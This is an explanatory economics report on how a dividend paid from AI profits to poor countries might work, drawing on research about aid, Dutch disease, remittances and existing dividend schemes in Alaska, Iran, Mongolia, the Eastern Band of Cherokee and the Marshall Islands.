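Jeffrey Sachs, the best-known supporter of more aid, argues that very poor countries are caught in a trap because families need nearly everything they produce to survive, so they cannot save and invest. In Burnside and Dollar's theoretical model of such a country, a one-off gift worth 15 percent of GDP raises growth from 0.35 to 1.35 percent a year, though only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent if the government also taxes output heavily. Sachs wanted enough money to pay for fertiliser, clinics, bednets and roads together, because he thought past aid had been too small to break the trap. According to Sahoo and colleagues, the UN Millennium Project, which Sachs directed, put the need at 0.54 percent of rich countries' national income by 2015, up from 0.25 percent in 2003.

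William Easterly, who helped overturn Burnside and Dollar's result, doubts that outsiders can plan a country's way out of poverty. He argues that planners in Washington suffer no consequences when a project fails, and that the people it was meant to help cannot vote them out. He accepts that some aid works, especially in health, and wants donors to try smaller things, ask recipients what they think and drop what fails.

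The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo goes further in her 2009 book *Dead Aid*, arguing that decades of aid to African governments fed corruption and left rulers with less reason to answer to their own citizens. She wants governments to replace this aid with trade, investment and borrowing on commercial terms. Her criticism excludes emergency relief and charity.

The growth studies do not settle this argument, but they are evidence against its extremes. An effect of 0.1 to 0.35 points is much smaller than a country needs to escape the kind of trap Sachs describes. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that aid usually makes countries poorer, though aid may still do so in some. Easterly's view fits a small and uneven effect best, partly because he claims less.

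Sachs could object that families cannot buy a road or a vaccination campaign with dividends of $100 each. Easterly would probably like that recipients decide what to buy, but dislike a single fund that runs the same scheme in fifty countries. Moyo's main complaint would apply much less to money that never passes through a ministry, unless governments found a way to take it.

### How little of the argument is about cash

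Most of the aid in these studies paid for projects, foreign advisers and government budgets. Burnside and Dollar found that aid from individual donor countries went largely into government consumption, meaning day-to-day spending such as salaries, which had no clear effect on growth. Payments to individuals would not go into government consumption. No country in these studies received most of its aid as cash for households, so their findings, whether positive or null, provide little evidence about the effects of cash.

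Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that sharing technology has advantages over sending money, especially over official aid with its "conditionalities and distortions". Unconditional payments would avoid the conditionalities but could still cause distortions.

Growth is also an odd way to judge a dividend, because GDP measures what a country produces and a gift from abroad is not production. If a fund sends a family $500 and the family spends it all on imported rice, the family eats better but GDP stays the same. A dividend could therefore achieve its purpose without showing up in any study of growth.

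Sahoo and colleagues' cost estimate relies only on this simpler effect. Earlier economists who estimated the cost of ending poverty had to assume that aid would produce enough growth, which one team admitted was "a highly speculative exercise". But without growth the payments can never stop, because most families would be poor again the year after the payments ended.

### How foreign money can hurt exporters

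*Dutch disease* is the harm to a country's exporters when an inflow of foreign money raises local prices or the value of the currency. The name comes from the Netherlands, where manufacturers struggled after the country began exporting natural gas. Aid, gas exports or a dividend can all cause it, since each brings in foreign currency.

Suppose an AI fund starts paying everyone in a country whose currency is the crown.

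1. The fund has dollars, but people need crowns to buy things at the local market, so the fund sells its dollars for crowns.
2. With so many dollars for sale, the price of a dollar falls from 100 crowns to 90.
3. A tea grower sells her tea abroad at the world price of $2 a kilo. She used to get 200 crowns for it and now gets 180.
4. Her pickers, driver and electricity still cost 190 crowns a kilo. She was making 10 crowns on each kilo and is now losing 10.

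A fixed exchange rate does not necessarily protect the grower. To keep the dollar at 100 crowns, the central bank has to buy the fund's dollars with newly created crowns. As people spend these crowns, shops and builders compete for workers, and wages rise. The grower still gets 200 crowns a kilo, but her costs may climb to 210. Economists describe both cases using the *real exchange rate*, the price of a country's goods relative to foreign goods in the same currency.

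Some of this is how a country benefits from foreign money. Dollars are useful only for buying things from abroad, so the country gains by importing more than it exports. A stronger crown also makes fuel, medicine and phones cheaper for everyone, including people who receive no payment.

Rajan and Subramanian (2009), in *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth*, note that almost every country with a long period of growth since the Second World War greatly expanded its manufacturing exports. Firms that sell abroad may learn better methods, which spread when their workers change jobs. If a strong currency closes the factories, the country loses this learning as well as the sales, and any lasting damage comes from the lost learning. Rajan and Subramanian do not claim to have proved that exports cause growth through such learning.

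### What happened to factories in countries that received aid

Rajan and Subramanian tested the idea by comparing industries within the same country. A war or a bad harvest is likely to hurt a clothing factory and a brewery alike, but a strong currency hurts the clothing factory more because the factory sells abroad. If industries that usually export fall further behind in countries with more aid, the currency is a likely cause.

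Rajan and Subramanian's main sample covered 32 countries in the 1980s. For each extra 1 percent of GDP in aid, industries that typically export a lot grew about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than other industries. For textiles, clothing, leather and footwear, the gap was about 1 percentage point. These gaps are large given that the average industry grew by only 1.8 percent a year. Countries with more aid also had more overvalued currencies. Once Rajan and Subramanian allowed for overvaluation, the direct link between aid and exporters' growth became much weaker, as we would expect if aid slowed that growth through overvaluation.

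The design is better than most comparisons between countries, but it shows only that exporting industries grew more slowly than other industries, and the whole economy could still have grown. The study also leaves out farms and mines, which produce much of what the poorest countries export. To check whether aid was the cause, Rajan and Subramanian used the same predicted aid that Clemens and colleagues had criticised.

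Owen Barder replied in *Aid, income and dutch disease* that aid is highly unlikely to harm a country's development overall through this channel. Other economists doubt that aid usually affects the exchange rate. Jarotschkin and Kraay (2013), in *Aid, Disbursement Delays, and the Real Exchange Rate*, found little evidence that aid causes a significant rise in the real exchange rate. They used the fact that donors often pay for projects years after approving them, so the money that arrives this year is not a response to this year's crisis.

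Results also differ by country. According to *Aid, the Real Exchange Rate and Why Policy Matters*, aid raised the real exchange rate in Morocco between 1980 and 2009 but had no effect in Tunisia. Fielding and Gibson, in *Aid and Dutch Disease in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found similarly varied effects across 26 African countries.

### Whether cash would be worse than other aid

The effect of transfers on prices and the exchange rate depends heavily on what people buy. If a recipient buys an imported phone, the importer needs dollars to pay for it. Those dollars then leave the country, so they don't push up the crown for long. Spending on local goods is a problem only if nobody can produce more of them. In the Kenyan villages, where millers and shopkeepers had time to spare, a large inflow of cash barely moved prices.

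Cash may push up wages less than a new hospital would. Rajan and Subramanian explain that aid for health and education often competes for scarce skilled workers, which pushes up wages. Families who spend a dividend on food and roofs mainly create work for farmers and labourers, who are usually plentiful.

A dividend, however, would mostly pay for consumption. Fielding and Gibson argue that aid raises the real exchange rate to the extent that it raises consumer spending, while investment in export industries can offset this. In a theoretical model by Prati, Sahay and Tressel (2005), aid that people consume early shrinks the export sector and lowers later productivity. Families in the cash trials did invest part of the money, often in animals or small shops, but families would not use their dividends to build large export infrastructure such as ports.

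A central bank can limit the rise in its currency by buying some of the incoming dollars. Blanchard, Adler and de Carvalho Filho, in *Can Foreign Exchange Intervention Stem Exchange Rate Pressures*, found that currencies rose less after an inflow of foreign money in countries whose central banks bought more. But the dollars a central bank holds in reserve don't pay for imports, so when recipients spend their extra local currency, other people have to consume less unless local producers can supply more. Buying dollars can spread the use of a sudden inflow over several years, but it is poorly suited to a permanent inflow because the country would be saving most of the gift forever.

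### An inflow worth 16 percent of GDP

The aid in these studies was much smaller than an ambitious dividend would be. The countries in Rajan and Subramanian's study received aid of about 5 percent of GDP on average. If foreigners paid for all of the anti-poverty programme that Sahoo and colleagues costed, it would add 16 percent of GDP to the average country's existing aid of 7 percent, for a total of 23 percent. This average gives Burundi as much weight as India, and the programme would add a far smaller share of GDP in countries where few people are extremely poor.

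Governments could pay for part of the programme with their own taxes, which would bring in no foreign currency. But tax revenue rises slowly. Sahoo and colleagues cite figures for 18 countries in which it grew from 8 to 25 percent of GDP over a century. At that pace, raising an extra 16 percent of GDP would take more than 90 years.

*Unveiling the effects of foreign exchange intervention* (Adler, Lisack and Mano, 2019) gives a rough idea of the effect on the currency. It estimates that when a central bank buys foreign currency worth 1 percent of GDP, the real exchange rate falls by 1.4 to 1.7 percent. A fund that sells dollars for local money does the opposite, so the real exchange rate should rise. The table assumes that the effect is proportional to the inflow.

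| Inflow | Share of GDP | Rise in real exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average aid in 2023 | 7 percent | 10 to 12 percent |
| $100 for everyone, where GDP is $1,000 per person | 10 percent | 14 to 17 percent |
| Cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent | 16 percent | 22 to 27 percent |

After a rise of 22 to 27 percent, an exporter's dollars would buy 18 to 21 percent less local labour and goods. Few exporters make enough profit to absorb that loss and survive. The second row shows that even a modest dividend is a large inflow for a very poor country.

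A stronger currency would also affect recipients, because each dollar would buy less local food. A fund that had calculated how many dollars a family needed to reach the poverty line would have to send more, which would push the currency up again.

These percentages are only illustrative and are not a sound basis for planning a programme. An estimate based on a central bank's ordinary purchases may not hold for an inflow of 16 percent of GDP every year. A central bank also swaps one financial asset for another, whereas families would spend the money. If families spent 40 cents of each dollar on imports, only about 9.6 percent of GDP would push up the currency, and the same calculation would give a rise of 13 to 16 percent.

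Economists know little about the size of the effect. Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate by Beltran and He that is, per dollar, roughly seven times the one by Adler and colleagues. Beltran and He studied investment funds that had to buy a country's bonds because an index had changed. An inflow of 0.09 percent of GDP raised the currency's value by 1 percent within days, and only part of the rise had faded a year later. At that rate, an inflow of 16 percent of GDP would raise it by almost 180 percent, which is not believable. One likely reason the estimate is so high is that other investors bought at the same time, so the true inflow was larger than the measured one.

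A fund could reduce the risk by starting with small payments and raising them over several years. Farmers and importers would have time to supply more, and the central bank could monitor prices. Payments that followed the share prices of AI companies would be worse for exporters than steady ones, since the currency could jump when share prices rose, and factories that closed as a result may not reopen when it dropped again.

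There is also some evidence that money sent straight to families is less harmful than aid. In an earlier version of their work on Dutch disease, Rajan and Subramanian found that remittances did not seem to hurt exporters the way aid did.

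## What remittances show about money sent to families abroad

Remittances are the largest existing flow of private cash to households across borders. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* reports that migrants sent about $856 billion in 2024, including $653 billion to low- and middle-income countries. Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026) cites a newer figure from the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) of $728.6 billion sent to those countries in 2025. The two organisations may count differently, so comparing their totals does not reliably show one year's growth. IFAD estimates that about 220 million people abroad support 1.1 billion relatives. Its 2025 total works out at roughly $660 per relative a year, more than six times a dividend of $100.

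The 2025 remittance total was more than four times official aid. UN DESA's *Monthly Briefing on the World Economic Situation and Prospects* (2025) shows that in 2023 and 2024 remittances to developing countries exceeded the combined total of aid and foreign direct investment (money that foreign companies put into local businesses). The countries that qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans received $189 billion in remittances in 2024, compared with $66 billion in foreign direct investment, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*.

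Some economies depend heavily on remittances. The World Bank estimates that in 2024 they equalled 45 percent of GDP in Tajikistan, 38 percent in Tonga, 27 percent in Nicaragua and Lebanon, and 26 percent in Samoa. Remittances exceed 10 percent of GDP in 23 countries and are larger than exports in nine, according to IFAD figures reported by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *2025年流向中低收入国家移民汇款达7286亿美元* (2026). The same figures show that Africa received $124 billion in 2025, about 17 percent of the total.

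Sending money abroad costs an average of 6.36 percent of the amount sent, according to the World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide*. In late 2024 the average was 8.16 percent for sub-Saharan Africa, the most expensive region, 13.4 percent for bank transfers worldwide, and about 4.4 percent for transfers paid for with mobile money. A dividend fund should pay a lower percentage than any of these, since it could exchange its dollars in bulk and then use local payment systems.

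### Why families with migrants are hard to compare

A family with a daughter nursing in London is usually better off than its neighbours, but it may have been better off before she left. It could afford her training and her ticket, and it may be more ambitious or better connected. Simply comparing the family with its neighbours can therefore overstate the effect of remittances. It can also understate the effect, if a family sends someone abroad because its farm has failed.

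Researchers can measure the error in the small Pacific state of Tonga. More Tongans want to move to New Zealand than its special visa quota allows, so New Zealand picks among the applicants by lottery. Winners and losers all wanted to go, so the two groups differ only by luck. David McKenzie, John Gibson and Steven Stillman found in *How Important Is Selection?* (2010) that moving raised a winner's income by 263 percent within about a year. When they estimated the same gain by several of the usual methods, ignoring the lottery, most of the estimates were 20 to 82 percent too high.

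### Filipino families and the crisis of 1997

The economist Dean Yang studied another source of luck, the Asian financial crisis. When it began in July 1997, Filipinos were working in dozens of countries, which they had not chosen with the crisis in mind. By October 1998, the US dollar and the main Middle Eastern currencies had risen about 50 percent against the Philippine peso and the Japanese yen had risen 32 percent, while the Korean won had fallen 4 percent. A driver in Saudi Arabia could send his family about 50 percent more pesos from the same wage, while a factory worker in Korea could send slightly fewer.

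In *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment* (2008), Yang compared how these families' lives changed. When a migrant's currency rose 10 percent, the family received about 6 percent more pesos, so the migrant sent a little less foreign currency and kept part of the gain. Families whose migrants' currencies rose more kept children in school longer, had them work less and spent more on education. They also put more hours into their own businesses and were more likely to start ones that needed some capital, such as transport or manufacturing.

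This resembles the results for small businesses in the Kenyan cash trials. But the families in Yang's study also had a relative abroad whose future earnings had gone up and who might stay longer as a result, so some of the investment may have been a response to those prospects.

Khanna, Theoharides, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Abundance from Abroad*, followed the same shock for about two decades, this time comparing provinces. They measured each province's luck roughly as:

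shock = sum over all destinations of (migrant income per resident × rise in that country's currency)

Suppose migrants from two provinces each earn $100 per resident of their home province. The crisis adds the equivalent of $50 per resident if the migrants are all in Saudi Arabia, but $14 if they are split evenly between Japan and Korea. The researchers asked whether provinces with larger gains did better later.

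In the Philippines, places where migrants' incomes rose more pulled further ahead of other places over time. Residents became better educated, later migrants got more skilled jobs, and incomes rose by much more than the initial rise in migrant income. Roughly three-quarters of the long-run gain came from income earned inside the Philippines. Using a model, the researchers estimate that education accounts for about a quarter of the total gain.

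This is the most encouraging long-run evidence for a dividend in the remittance literature, because the exchange-rate changes lasted and so worked more like a steady payment than a single gift. It is still risky to assume a dividend would have the same effects, for two reasons. Part of the benefit came through better jobs abroad, and a dividend would not give people access to those jobs. The provinces also share one currency and one central government, so comparing them misses national side effects, as the comparisons between Kenyan villages did.

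### What the relatives of lottery winners gained

Results from the Tongan visa lottery are less encouraging for relatives who stay behind. A winner can take a spouse and young children to New Zealand, but not parents or siblings. In the first years, these relatives did not clearly gain. They received remittances but had lost a worker, and on some measures they were worse off than the families of losing applicants.

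*The Long-term Impacts of International Migration* (Gibson, McKenzie, Rohorua and Stillman, 2018) revisits the migrants almost a decade after the first moves. Their income gains had lasted, and their immediate families consumed more, saved more and ate a more varied diet. Most of those families lived in New Zealand by then. The researchers found no measurable effect on the extended family.

A lottery in Bangladesh is closer to the usual remittance case, because the workers went to Malaysia on temporary contracts and their families stayed at home. Mobarak, Sharif and Shrestha surveyed 3,512 applicants five years after the lottery (*Returns to International Migration*, 2023). About 76 percent of winners had worked abroad, compared with 19 percent of losers. Migrants' incomes more than tripled, and consumption per person in their households rose 22 percent.

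The benefit of migration to families at home depends on who leaves, who stays and how much the migrant sends. A family that gets a dividend doesn't have to give up a worker, so each dollar should be worth more to it than a remitted dollar.

### The missing growth

Despite these benefits to families, countries that receive a lot of remittances mostly don't grow faster. In *Do Workers' Remittances Promote Economic Growth?*, Barajas, Chami and colleagues (2009) looked at 84 countries between 1970 and 2004 and concluded that the effect on growth was at best zero.

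Michael Clemens and David McKenzie give three reasons in *Why Don't Remittances Appear to Affect Growth?* (2018). The first is measurement. They estimate that about four-fifths of the recorded rise in remittances to developing countries between 1990 and 2010 came from better counting. Central banks had begun to record transfers that people were already making, so this part of the rise could not produce new growth.

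Their second reason is that these comparisons would usually miss an effect even if remittances raised growth by a worthwhile amount. Growth rates differ between countries by several percentage points a year for many reasons, and there are fewer than 200 countries to compare.

Third, remittances rise mainly because more people leave. If a welder who produces $2,000 a year at home moves to Dubai and sends back $3,000, his home country's GDP falls by the $2,000 he used to produce. The remittances don't count as GDP, but if his family's spending leads local businesses to produce another $1,500, GDP ends up $500 lower than before he left. He is certainly better off, and his family may be too, even though GDP has fallen.

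The first two problems would also affect studies of a dividend, but the third would not. If a fund sent that family $3,000 and the welder stayed, the same spending would raise GDP by $1,500. The weak growth record of remittances is therefore poor evidence that a dividend would not raise growth, though it is a good reason not to promise a boom.

Remittances are still hard to measure. IFAD's recorded total nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, while the number of migrants from these countries rose 28 percent. If these figures are accurate, the average migrant now sends about 50 percent more, and American inflation would account for much of that increase. Clemens warns in *The Geography of Remittances* (2026) that information on these flows has got worse in recent years.

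### Currencies and work

The studies disagree about whether remittances harm exporters by strengthening the currency. Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Susan Pozo, in *Workers' Remittances and the Real Exchange Rate* (2004), found that doubling remittances raised the real exchange rate by about 22 percent in 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Using data from 109 countries, Lartey, Mandelman and Acosta (2012) found that remittances also shifted production from exports towards local services, particularly where the exchange rate was fixed. Rajan and Subramanian found no sign that remittances hurt exporting industries.

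In a country where remittances start at 5 percent of GDP, the Latin American estimate implies that the currency rises by more than 4 percent for each extra 1 percent of GDP in remittances, compared with the 1.4 to 1.7 percent that Adler and colleagues found for central bank purchases. Remittances may also rise when an economy is booming and its currency is strong for other reasons, which would make the estimate too high. Still, a large dividend could pose a greater risk to exporters than the central bank figures suggest.

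Recent events in Latin America show how a rise in the local currency can lead migrants to send more dollars, which can push the currency up further. The Mexican peso has gained 15 percent since January 2025, so each dollar buys about 13 percent fewer pesos. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026) describes migrants sending more dollars to protect what their families can buy. If they responded as the Filipinos Yang studied did, they would send about 6 percent more dollars and their families would still get 8 percent fewer pesos. A fund that tried to keep families at a poverty line would also have to send more dollars as the currency rose, and this could raise it again.

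One worry about remittances is that relatives who can count on the money will stop looking for jobs. Chami, Fullenkamp and Jahjah (2003) argued in an IMF working paper that migrants cannot see whether their relatives are really unable to find work, so the relatives have a reason not to try very hard. Household studies find milder effects. In Mexico, Amuedo-Dorantes and Pozo found that men in families that received remittances worked about as much overall but moved between types of job, while women in rural areas worked less. Pablo Acosta found a similar pattern in El Salvador, where women and children worked less and men's labour force participation did not change.

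It is not obviously a loss when women leave poorly paid farm work or children stop working. A dividend would also remove the problem Chami and his co-authors describe. The brother would receive the same sum whether or not he found a job, so he would gain nothing by staying idle.

### The American tax on cash remittances

Since January 2026, the United States has taxed remittances at 1 percent if the sender pays with cash, a money order or a cashier's check. Transfers from bank accounts and by card are exempt. The sender owes the tax and the transfer company collects it, according to the IRS (2026), the American tax agency.

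CGD's *Even at 1 Percent, the US Remittance Tax Hits Poor Countries Hard* recounts that the first version of the bill taxed remittances from noncitizens at 5 percent, and that the rate fell to 3.5 percent after the Mexican government and others objected. The Senate then cut the rate to 1 percent but extended the tax to citizens. Congress's forecasters expected this version to raise nearly $10 billion over ten years.

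A 1 percent tax can add a lot to the cost of a transfer. The IRS's proposed rules, *Excise Tax on Remittance Transfers* (2026), use average fees of 5.56 percent on $200 and 3.81 percent on $500. At those rates, the tax raises the total cost of sending the two sums by 18 and 26 percent, respectively. The IRS estimates that 1.1 to 1.3 million households a year pay cash for transfers through companies other than banks, accounting for 30 to 36 percent of those transfers. AidData's *A 1% remittance tax that hits the poor hardest* objects that the people who pay in cash are disproportionately poor and undocumented migrants.

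CGD expected Mexico alone to lose more than $1.5 billion a year. It thought the exemptions would matter little, because companies such as Western Union handle most of the money going to Latin America. But a customer can pay Western Union with a debit card. In Boussidan (2026), *Dollars Continue Flowing to the Dominican Republic*, Manuel Orozco of the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, says that more than 80 percent of Dominican migrants have a bank account and 60 percent sent money digitally before the tax began.

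Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean rose 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and the Inter-American Development Bank saw no sign of a significant effect from the tax. Mexico received more than $6 billion in October, 6.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to El Economista's *Remesas superan los 6,000 millones de dólares en octubre* (2026).

These totals can't show what would have happened without the tax, since the weak dollar was pushing remittances up at the same time. Totals can also rise while some families lose their transfers, for example because a son has been deported. Guatemala received 8 percent more in the first quarter, yet Smith (2026) reports in *Declive silencioso de remesas* that fewer Guatemalan households are receiving remittances.

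States can add their own taxes. Tennessee has passed a $10 charge on transfers under $500, with a further 2 percent on larger ones (Pizzolato, 2026, *Tennessee remittance tax adds to Trump's immigration crackdown*). On a $300 transfer, that is 3.3 percent, more than three times the federal rate. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November could lead to the repeal of the federal tax, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Prevén revés a impuesto de 1% en las remesas a México* (2026).

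The federal tax covers only individuals who send money for personal or family reasons, so an AI fund would not owe it, but its history suggests that such a fund could be taxed too. Congress was willing to tax private gifts to poor families abroad, and it softened the tax partly because banks and a foreign government lobbied. Migrants can avoid the tax by getting a different card, whereas a single fund sending billions of dollars a year would be harder to hide and much easier to tax.

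### How a dividend would differ

A migrant chooses who gets the money and usually knows them well. She can hear within hours that her mother is in hospital, and no official has to check that the family needs help. But people with no relative abroad get nothing, and they are often the poorest, because a passport, a recruiter's fee and a plane ticket cost more than they could save in years. Remittances to low- and middle-income countries are already 2.4 times the $304 billion that Sahoo and colleagues think would nearly end extreme poverty under the old poverty line, yet more than 800 million people are still extremely poor. The people running a dividend would know far less about each family, but they could reach families with no relative abroad.

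Remittances also tend to rise when families at home lose income. Yang and HwaJung Choi's *Are Remittances Insurance?* (2007) used rainfall to study income losses among Filipino families and found that migrants replaced about 60 percent of the lost income. A flat dividend would stay the same in a drought, and one tied to share prices could fall during one. A fund could provide some of this insurance by paying extra after a bad harvest, but it would need more rules and there would be more room for argument about who qualifies.

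Migrants keep sending money home out of affection, duty and often the hope of returning. These are strong motives. CGD cites figures showing that Guatemalans in the United States send home 45 percent of their income on average, and Mexicans 16.7 percent. In 2025, when many feared deportation, migrants drew on savings and worked longer hours, and remittances to Central America rose 20 percent. Taxpayers and shareholders don't have these motives to send money to strangers in Malawi, so a dividend would need to be required by law or contract.

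Affection cannot help a migrant who loses her job, however. The number of Mexican migrants in the American labour force was 730,000 lower in early 2026 than a year before, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. The Inter-American Dialogue (2026) estimates that over 4 percent of Mexican migrants who had been sending money stopped in 2025. (Whether families' reliance on relatives lets governments neglect them is a separate question.)

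Immigration enforcement is a more likely cause of that decline than AI. No published study seems to have measured whether AI is displacing migrants who send money home. Many of them work on farms, on building sites or in care, where chatbots are of little use. The closest evidence comes from the United States, which ended a programme for Mexican farm workers in 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) found that American farm wages did not rise afterwards, partly because growers switched to machines such as tomato harvesters.

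If robots eventually did this work more cheaply than migrants, remittances could fall while AI companies' profits rose. A dividend funded from those profits would grow at the same time, but a village in Honduras that had lived on remittances might be too well off to qualify for it.

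## Dividends already paid from shared wealth

Migrants keep sending money home out of affection, but a fund that pays strangers would have to rely on rules. Alaska, Iran, Mongolia, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Marshall Islands have each paid a whole population from shared wealth. Only the Marshallese payments depend mainly on foreign money, but the other schemes show what can happen to a dividend when a government runs short of money or prices rise.

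### Alaska's oil money

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, including those from oil companies, to be invested through the Alaska Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings, which also pay for the dividend, but they cannot spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution.

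A state law sets out the formula:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's income over the last five years) / number of eligible residents

If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, the state would pay out $2.1 billion, or $3,500 to each of 600,000 residents. Basing the payment on five years of income keeps one bad year in the stock market from wiping it out.

After oil prices fell in 2014, Alaska, which has no state income tax or sales tax to replace the lost revenue, ran large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula does not oblige the state to pay. The legislature must approve the money each year, and the governor can veto it.

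Legislators have chosen the amount in the yearly budget ever since. A 2018 law lets them withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and they split the money between dividends and public services. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, but in 2025 it was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have given. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and American prices have more than tripled since.

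Cutting Alaska's dividend works like taxing every resident the same amount. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000 whatever it earns, so the poorest Alaskans lose the largest share of their income.

The dividend does not seem to have stopped Alaskans from working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people cut their hours while others found work because recipients spent more in local shops and restaurants. The study covers only one unusual state, but it follows a permanent payment over decades, which none of the cash trials has done.

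### Fixed sums in Iran and Mongolia

Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes, and they lost their value much faster. For decades the government had shared oil wealth by keeping fuel very cheap, which mostly helped people with cars and large homes. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, and began paying 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate, for each person who registered. More than 90 percent of the population registered. The payments equaled more than a quarter of the median household's income.

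The payments cost more than the higher prices brought in, and the law did not link them to inflation. By 2014 consumer prices had more than doubled, so the same 455,000 rials bought less than half as much. Sanctions and the falling rial caused much of this inflation. The government could reduce the payment's real value by leaving the amount unchanged, without a vote or an announcement.

Iranian critics said cash transfers made poor people lazy. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) tested this with surveys that followed the same households before and after the payments began. It found no evidence that the transfers reduced work, and self-employed men seem to have worked more.

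Mongolia promised its dividend before it had the money. In the 2008 election campaign, one of the two main parties offered each citizen 1 million tögrög from mining and the other offered 1.5 million, several hundred dollars or more at the time. The government began payments in 2010, relying partly on advances from foreign investors in the huge Oyu Tolgoi copper mine, which did not ship any copper until 2013. By 2011 each citizen was getting 21,000 tögrög a month, about $17.

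The government spent heavily during a mining boom, when prices were already rising fast, and had little left when the boom ended. It stopped the universal payments in 2012 and went back to paying only for children. In *Resources-to-Cash*, Yeung and Howes (2015) call the episode a cautionary tale. An AI fund could make the same mistake if it promised payments based on the expected value of companies that had yet to make a profit.

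### Casino profits and the Eastern Band of Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared its casino profits with its members since the 1990s. Yelizarova puts the payments at $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, far more than Alaska's. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until the children are adults, and often requires them to take a course in managing money before they receive the funds.

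These payments have stronger legal protection than Alaska's dividend. Tribal law entitles each enrolled member to a share. Federal law requires the US Interior Department to approve a tribe's plan for making such payments, so the tribe's elected leaders can't simply redirect the money in a difficult year. Members also keep their payments if they move out of state, unlike Alaskans, who lose the dividend if they leave permanently.

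The legal protection covers a share of the profits rather than a fixed sum. When the casino closed for about two months in 2020, there was less profit to share. A claim on AI profits would carry the same risk, and a sudden drop would be much harder on a family in extreme poverty than on most American families.

The payments also produced some of the best long-run evidence on children. Researchers had been following both Cherokee and other children in the area since before the casino opened, so they could compare the two groups afterwards. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest families led to about one more year of schooling for their children by age 21. These children were also less likely to commit minor crimes as teenagers, and parents did not work less. The $4,000 a year is 40 times a $100 dividend,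 though many of the families that would get the $100 are far poorer.

### An American trust fund that pays Marshall Islanders

The nearest existing case of a cross-border dividend is Enra, a programme that began in the Marshall Islands in November 2025. Citizens living in this Pacific country of remote coral atolls can claim about $200 every quarter, whatever their income. The government hopes the programme will ease the cost of living and slow emigration. Nematova and Ryu report in *Beyond Cash*, an essay for the UN Development Programme, that the population fell from 53,158 in 2011 to 42,418 in 2021.

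The money comes from a fund set up under the Compact of Free Association, which governs the country's relations with the United States. The Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands has been a non-profit corporation in Washington since 2004, and both governments agreed to pay into it until 2023. The Marshallese government contributed $30 million at the start, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Government of the Marshall Islands Contributes Additional $650,000 to Trust Fund* (2015). But the fund's capital came mainly from the United States, as Johnson notes in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*, and investment returns have since added a great deal.

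The fund was originally meant to replace American grants once they ended. In 2023 the two governments agreed to extend the grants for 20 years and to let the fund pay individuals. They also agreed on $700 million in new contributions, according to the White House's letter to Congress, *Agreements with the Republic of the Marshall Islands* (2023). All of that money goes into a separate account for special needs, mainly on the outer atolls. The basic income draws on Account 1, which holds the old fund.

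American taxpayers provided most of the capital behind the Marshallese payments, which individuals abroad receive in cash. But the United States has a military base on Kwajalein Atoll in return, and President Biden's letter tied the agreements to American strategic interests in the region. The United States also tested nuclear weapons in the islands. Malawi can offer it nothing comparable, so the Marshallese case is weak evidence that Congress would pay for a dividend there.

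### How the payment rises and falls

The government can withdraw at most 4 percent of Account 1's average value over the last three years for which figures exist. The IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), a review of the country's economy, gives year-end values of about $568 million, $684 million and $832 million for fiscal 2022 to 2024. The limit for fiscal 2026 was therefore:

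0.04 × (568 + 684 + 832) / 3 = $27.8 million

The government budgeted $27 million, or 8.1 percent of GDP. The $800 a year per person is about 6 percent of the average wage in formal jobs.

Averaging softens the effect of bad years. The fund shrank by 15 percent in fiscal 2022, but such a fall after two steady years would lower the next limit by only 5 percent. Averaging also slows increases after good years. Account 1 held $1.03 billion by July 2026. If it stayed at that level for three years, the limit would rise to about $41 million, enough to pay 41,000 people $250 each a quarter.

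The first cut in payments came from rising enrollment, not from markets. In November 2025, the 33,119 people enrolled were due $201.92 each, according to Johnson's *Enrā week in RMI*. By the second payment, more than 40,000 people had signed up but the total was still $6.6 million, so each got about $160. Johnson's *Enra bump up* reports that the World Bank then added $3.2 million for the next two quarters to bring payments back to about $200. The August payment was $215.85 for each of 40,714 people, according to the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed*.

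A dividend that started in the poorest communities and then expanded to others would have the same problem, because equal shares of a fixed sum shrink as more people claim them. Its founders would have to increase the fund in proportion to the number of recipients, or break their promise to the first ones.

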